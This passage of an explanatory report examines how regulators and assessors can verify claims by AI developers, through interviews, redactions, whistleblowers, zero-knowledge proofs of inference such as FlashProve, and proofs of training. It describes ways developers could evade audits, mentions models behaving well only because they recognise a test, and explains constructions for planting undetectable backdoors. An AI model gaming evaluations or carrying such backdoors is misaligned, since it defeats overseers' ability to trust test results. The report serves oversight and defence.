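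The choice of interviewees can matter more than their number. Suppose five of a company's 100 researchers know about a problem and would mention it if asked. An assessor that picks 15 of the 100 at random to interview has a 56% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company picks them, the chance can be zero, and the assessor's notes will look just as thorough.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників*. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews. Privacy matters because employees are unlikely to volunteer bad news if a manager will hear about the conversation.

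### Dismissals and whistleblowers

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The three publicly described the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and argued that such terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni said that nobody at the company had a good answer when asked why auditors had to negotiate for access Altman had already promised.

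The two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI's is about whether the researchers broke its rules and the researchers' is about whether those rules let outsiders learn enough. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the three researchers shared, with whom, and what they had permission to share. Their criticism of the programme is easier to assess, because readers can compare it with the terms that Apollo and OpenAI have published.

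Even a justified dismissal can discourage other employees from speaking. In the running example, a one-in-three chance of exposure after release is enough to keep a developer honest. Suppose ten employees know about the danger and each has a 4% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 34%, which is just enough. If fear of dismissal halves each employee's chance to 2%, the overall chance falls to 18%, and a lie gains the developer 45 on average. If the developer instead told only five employees about the danger, the overall chance would fall by nearly as much.

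Whistleblowers can report things that no assessor had permission to see, and they can do it without waiting for an audit. A copy of a test log is close to verifiable evidence. An employee's word is weaker, though somebody who risks a well-paid job to give a warning probably believes it. The same risk makes warnings rarer, so a regulator that hears none can't conclude much. Protecting whistleblowers would bring in more warnings, including more mistaken ones, and the regulator would need staff to sort through them. It can use a warning to decide which records to demand, so that it doesn't have to rely on the employee's word.

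### What a flagged redaction tells the reader

A flagged redaction is stronger evidence of danger when fewer developers have an innocent reason to redact. Suppose one system in five is dangerous, and a single piece of evidence about each system shows whether it is. Developers with dangerous systems always redact this evidence, and some developers with safe systems also redact it because it contains trade secrets.

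| Share of safe developers that redact | Probability that a redaction hides a danger | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | Block the release |
| 25% | 50% | Block the release |
| 80% | 24% | Allow the release |

In the first two cases, some developers with safe systems would reveal a trade secret to avoid being blocked, which would make the remaining redactions even more suspicious. But once more than about 62% of safe developers redact, the probability of danger is below 0.29, the threshold at which the regulator starts to block. A developer can then hide a danger, let the assessor flag the redaction and release the system anyway. Research at leading AI companies is probably closer to the last row, because a rival would value almost any detail of how they train their models.

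Narrow grounds for redaction, such as those in Anthropic's third tier, reduce the number of innocent redactions. The assessor's right to challenge a redaction helps more, because the assessor has seen the removed text and can state publicly that the developer had no good reason to remove it. The reader still can't see the evidence, and so has to trust the assessor about the redaction as well as about the system.

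The value of a favourable verdict depends on the assessor's competence and honesty, which readers can't easily tell apart. If an honest assessor that finds 80% of dangers reports finding none, the probability of danger falls from 20% to just under 5%. It falls only to 13% if the assessor hides half of what it finds, or if it is honest but finds only 40% of dangers. An outside expert could discover a mistake or an omission by repeating the analysis, but the redactions have removed the evidence needed to do so.

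For this reason METR disclosed facts about itself as well as Anthropic. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged, according to Bot Mutiny, that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A paid auditor faces the same pressure from the prospect of future fees.

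An assessor under such pressure is more believable when it criticises its host than when it reassures the public. If a lenient assessor never publishes unwelcome findings, any unwelcome finding must come from an honest one. METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration is one such finding. The headline estimate is harder to classify because both organisations might benefit from it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. METR depends on donations, and an alarming result could attract them. However, thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which suggests that they changed their minds because of the data.

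Honest assessors can also be wrong. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and its staff did not all agree on the final estimate. A second assessor with the same access could show how much the result depends on who did the analysis, but so far Anthropic has given only METR third-tier access.

A regulator could also read the unredacted report in confidence. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A company that redacts a report to keep secrets from its rivals has much less reason to withhold those secrets from a regulator that can protect them. Innocent refusals would then be rare, as in the first row of the table, so a developer that still refused would look very suspicious. The regulator would need staff who could follow 100 pages of technical argument,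 and computers secure enough to hold the secrets of several competing companies.

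## Can a regulator verify a claim without seeing the model?

A developer that redacts a report to protect its secrets also withholds its evidence. With cryptography, the developer can sometimes prove a claim about a test result, such as "our model refused all 500 questions", and the regulator can check the proof without seeing the model's weights or taking the developer's word.

### A fingerprint of the weights

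The developer first has to specify which model its claim is about. It does this by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights, which cryptographers call a commitment. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, which serves as the fingerprint. Changing one number in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that produce the same string. Once the developer has published the fingerprint, it can't pass off other weights as the originals.

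For a large model, the developer cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and hashes the results in pairs until one string is left. With a million blocks, the developer can prove that any one of them belongs to the model by revealing that block and about 20 intermediate strings. Adding random characters to each block before hashing stops outsiders from testing guesses about what is in it.

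A fingerprint doesn't show what the model does, though. A developer could publish the fingerprint of one model and use another to answer the regulator's questions.

### Proving an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben hides the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, Ann would have about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right every time. Her correct answers therefore convince Ben that the colours differ, but he doesn't learn which colour each ball is.

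For an AI model, the statement to check is "the weights with this fingerprint, given this question, produce this answer". Running a model mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, but a regulator can check a claimed result with three million. The regulator picks 1,000 random numbers, multiplies them through the two original tables in turn and separately through the claimed result, and compares the two outcomes. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near two billion, a wrong result has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing.

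Proof systems for AI models use more elaborate versions of this check. The developer publishes a fingerprint of every intermediate number in the calculation and then answers random challenges about them. It computes the challenges by hashing the proof so far, which prevents it from choosing convenient ones and means the regulator doesn't have to be present. Random masking keeps the weights and intermediate numbers secret.

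In an audit, the developer would publish the fingerprint before the regulator drew its questions at random, because a developer that saw the questions first could prepare a model for them. The developer would then return the answers with a proof, and the regulator would check the proof and score the answers. If the answers could be dangerous, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, the proof could cover the scoring too, so that only the score leaves the company. But a program would then have to do the scoring, because this kind of proof can't cover human judgement.

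### FlashProve and its rivals

Early systems were slow, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). In 2021 researchers could prove the results of image classifiers, and by 2024 they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in just under 15 minutes. In 2025 *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) concentrated on models the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Some recent figures are still projections; *NanoZK* (2026), for example, measured proofs only for small pieces of a network and estimated the speed for a model like GPT-2.

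Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. The fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to make and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

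Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives Anthropic's comparison of its system with two others, VerInf and Attestable. Solberg's system, Sable, competes with FlashProve.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time compared with running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 0.02 | not given |
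| Attestable | a different model | 53–77, by the company's own account | not given |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 44 | 41–50 times |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | about 110 | 70–95 times |

The developers used different chips and batch sizes, so the table gives only a rough ranking. Attestable hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't check its speed.

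Proving every reply to every customer would be too expensive at 70 times the normal cost, but a test involves far fewer replies. FlashProve would take about two and a half hours to prove the answers to a thousand multiple-choice questions of 1,024 tokens each on a single H100, a common AI chip. By default it proves only one token of each reply, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. It can also check every token of a longer reply, but to a looser standard.

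A limit of 1,024 tokens rules out most of the tests regulators care about, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack over several hours. Sable handles 16,384 tokens in under seven minutes, but its proofs don't hide the weights completely. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, which Anthropic doesn't show even to METR's embedded staff. Infobae says the time a proof takes might also leak information about the weights.

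The regulator has to trust the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. But according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match. A slower checking program written in Lean has a stronger guarantee, and a regulator could use it when a decision depends on a single proof. Some proof systems also start from secret numbers that somebody has to destroy, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) avoids these secrets for a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek, and systems that rely only on hash functions avoid them too.

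### The proof covers a copy of the model

AI chips round their calculations, and the rounding can depend on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable both convert the model into a version that uses only whole numbers, and the proof covers that version.

FlashProve's whole-number copy of a model behaves slightly differently from the 16-bit original. Solberg notes that the copy chose a different next token in 6.8% of positions on one set of text and 9.4% on another. Even at the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match completely less than once in a thousand times, if mismatches were independent. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched at every position. A mismatch is therefore no evidence that a developer substituted another model.

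The copy can also be less capable than the original, which matters when the regulator is testing for dangerous knowledge. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% and the original scored 83.2%. If the gap were similar and the regulator set a limit of 82.5%, a developer could truthfully prove that the copy was within the limit while selling an original that exceeded it. The regulator could require developers to give customers the copy too. Developers would probably object, because Solberg's copy generates text at 79% of the speed of a standard compressed version when busy.

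Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to FlashProve mainly because the calculations it proves don't match those the chips did. Song is an independent researcher, despite the system's name. Song's alternative proves the chips' own calculations, within a tolerance for rounding, and checks only a random sample of them. It took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

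Sampling takes little computation because it is designed to catch companies that cut corners to save money. If half the calculations are wrong, ten random checks will miss the problem about once in a thousand times. But by default the system accepts a reply even if the developer has skipped or replaced just under half of the work, or substituted just under half of the tokens. Lowering this limit from half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation. A developer hiding a danger might need to change only the few words that turn an answer into a refusal, and Song says the system isn't guaranteed to catch such small changes.

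### Trusting chips or re-running the model

Secure hardware lets a regulator check which model produced an answer while the model runs at close to its normal speed. A chip with a secret key built in by its manufacturer hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs the hash together with the model's answer. The regulator checks the signature.

The regulator then has to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and trust that nobody has tampered with the chip. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA's guarantee for the H100 excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks". That exclusion may be acceptable to a bank renting computers from a cloud company it trusts, but a regulator is checking on the party that owns the building and could take the chip apart. Song adds that the method depends on particular chips and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

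The regulator could instead run the model again and compare the results. *TOPLOC* makes this practical by storing only 258 bytes about the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens. In its tests, it caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But whoever does the checking needs the weights. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, proposes checking on machines inside a monitored facility, so the weights don't have to leave. The institute's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can reproduce the chips' rounding exactly, so a developer couldn't blame a mismatch on rounding. The facility design doesn't require the regulator to trust the chip's manufacturer, but it does require guards and inspectors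 who can keep the building secure.

### Proofs about training

A regulator may also want to know how the developer trained the model, such as whether it filtered out data about biological weapons. In principle, the developer could publish cryptographic fingerprints of its data, training program and starting weights, and then prove that every training step followed from the one before. The proof would also have to show that these steps produced the released weights, because otherwise the developer could prove one training run and sell a model from a different one.

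Proofs of training are far behind proofs that a model gave a particular answer. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. Llama 4 Maverick has 40,000 times as many parameters as that classifier.

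Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a less demanding method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer saves copies of the model during training, and the regulator repeats some of the stretches of training between copies. Suppose there are 1,000 stretches and the regulator repeats ten. If the developer used forbidden data in 50 of them, the regulator has a 40% chance of repeating at least one of those 50. If the developer used it in only one, the chance is 1%. For a model that cost 300 million dollars to train, repeating ten stretches would cost about 3 million dollars. The regulator would also need access to both the data and the weights.

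Even a perfect proof that the developer applied a filter wouldn't show that the filter worked. For example, a filter that deletes every document containing the word "anthrax" would miss documents that use only the bacterium's Latin name.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A regulator can be certain that a model refused 500 questions and still not know whether it would refuse the next one. Proving the result doesn't improve the test. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the developer can still prove that it behaved well.

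The developer can also exploit what the proof doesn't cover. Solberg notes that a truncated reply still passes FlashProve's check as a shorter reply. A model might begin with "I can't help with that" and then help anyway, and the developer could submit only the first sentence. The regulator should therefore require proof that the model had finished its answer, which Sable provides.

A developer that chooses its own tests can still prove only the good results. It can also publish fingerprints of 20 slightly different versions of a model and submit the one that does best. The regulator therefore needs to choose the test questions itself and count how many fingerprints the developer has published.

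A regulator may also want to check that customers get the model it tested. Participants in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) considered proofs of which version is running feasible and commercially useful. Suppose a developer secretly sends one request in twenty to a different model. If the regulator picks 59 replies at random and asks for proofs, it has a 95% chance of picking at least one that the developer can't prove came from the tested model. It can ask after the replies have gone out, so the developer can't give those requests special treatment. But this works only if the developer can prove that its other replies did come from the tested model, which for now means serving the whole-number version. The product may also include filters, hidden instructions and tools that a proof about the weights doesn't cover.

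No proof about one model can show that the developer has no others. In a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026), Anthropic has suggested that proofs like FlashProve's could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Such rules would have to cover training and internal use, where a company could hide a model by not publishing its fingerprint. To find that model, a regulator would need to count chips, measure their electricity use or hear from an insider.

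### Backdoors that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, shows that a regulator who demands the weights because proofs leave so much unverified can still miss a backdoor when inspecting them. A backdoor is a hidden feature that lets someone who knows a secret control a model's output, for instance by making tiny changes to a loan application so that the model approves it.

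One of their constructions can add a backdoor to any model. It adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives whatever output the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so black-box testing won't reveal it. But an inspector who could read the model's instructions might notice the signature check.

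Another backdoor stays hidden even when the regulator inspects the weights and the training data. It works in a simple kind of model whose first layer is made of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers so that they contain a secret pattern, and otherwise trains the model honestly. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the model's decision by slightly altering the input. Without the pattern, distinguishing these numbers from ordinary random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time.

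The proof of this guarantee depends on that belief and covers only simple classifiers. If the cryptographers are right, no general method can certify that a model has no backdoor just by looking at its weights. The paper doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor this well in a chatbot, or that other backdoors are hard to find.

A proof of training might not help either, because the attacker follows the training procedure correctly and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. The regulator could prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself. It might also be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that this is possible when the task the model has learned is simple enough in a mathematical sense.

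### Cheaper audits of the same quality

In the running example, an audit costs 40. Suppose proofs cut this to 10 by removing the need for secure rooms or weeks of work at the developer's office. A regulator that has committed to an audit rule must still audit 31% of "safe" reports, but its audit spending falls from 10 to 2.5 per developer. A regulator that audits only when it seems worthwhile gains more. The share of dangerous developers who lie falls from 21% to 5%, and the total loss falls from 42 to about 10, which matches the best the regulator could do with ordinary audits if it had committed to a rule in advance.

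The effect on the detection probability d is more limited. Let v be the probability that the test finds the danger when the regulator tests the real system, and s the probability that the developer gets away with submitting a safe one instead. Then

d = v(1 − s)

If v is 0.8 and s is 0.75, d is only 0.2, too low for any audit rate to deter lying. Proofs that rule out substitution reduce s to zero and raise d to 0.8. But if the test finds only one danger in five, d can't exceed 0.2 even with perfect proofs.

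The regulator could spend the money it saves on different tests. If two tests each find 20% of dangers and their misses are independent, together they find 36%, and the regulator can deter lying by auditing 69% of "safe" reports. Four such tests find 59%, so it needs to audit only 42%. If all the tests miss the same dangers, using four still finds only 20%.
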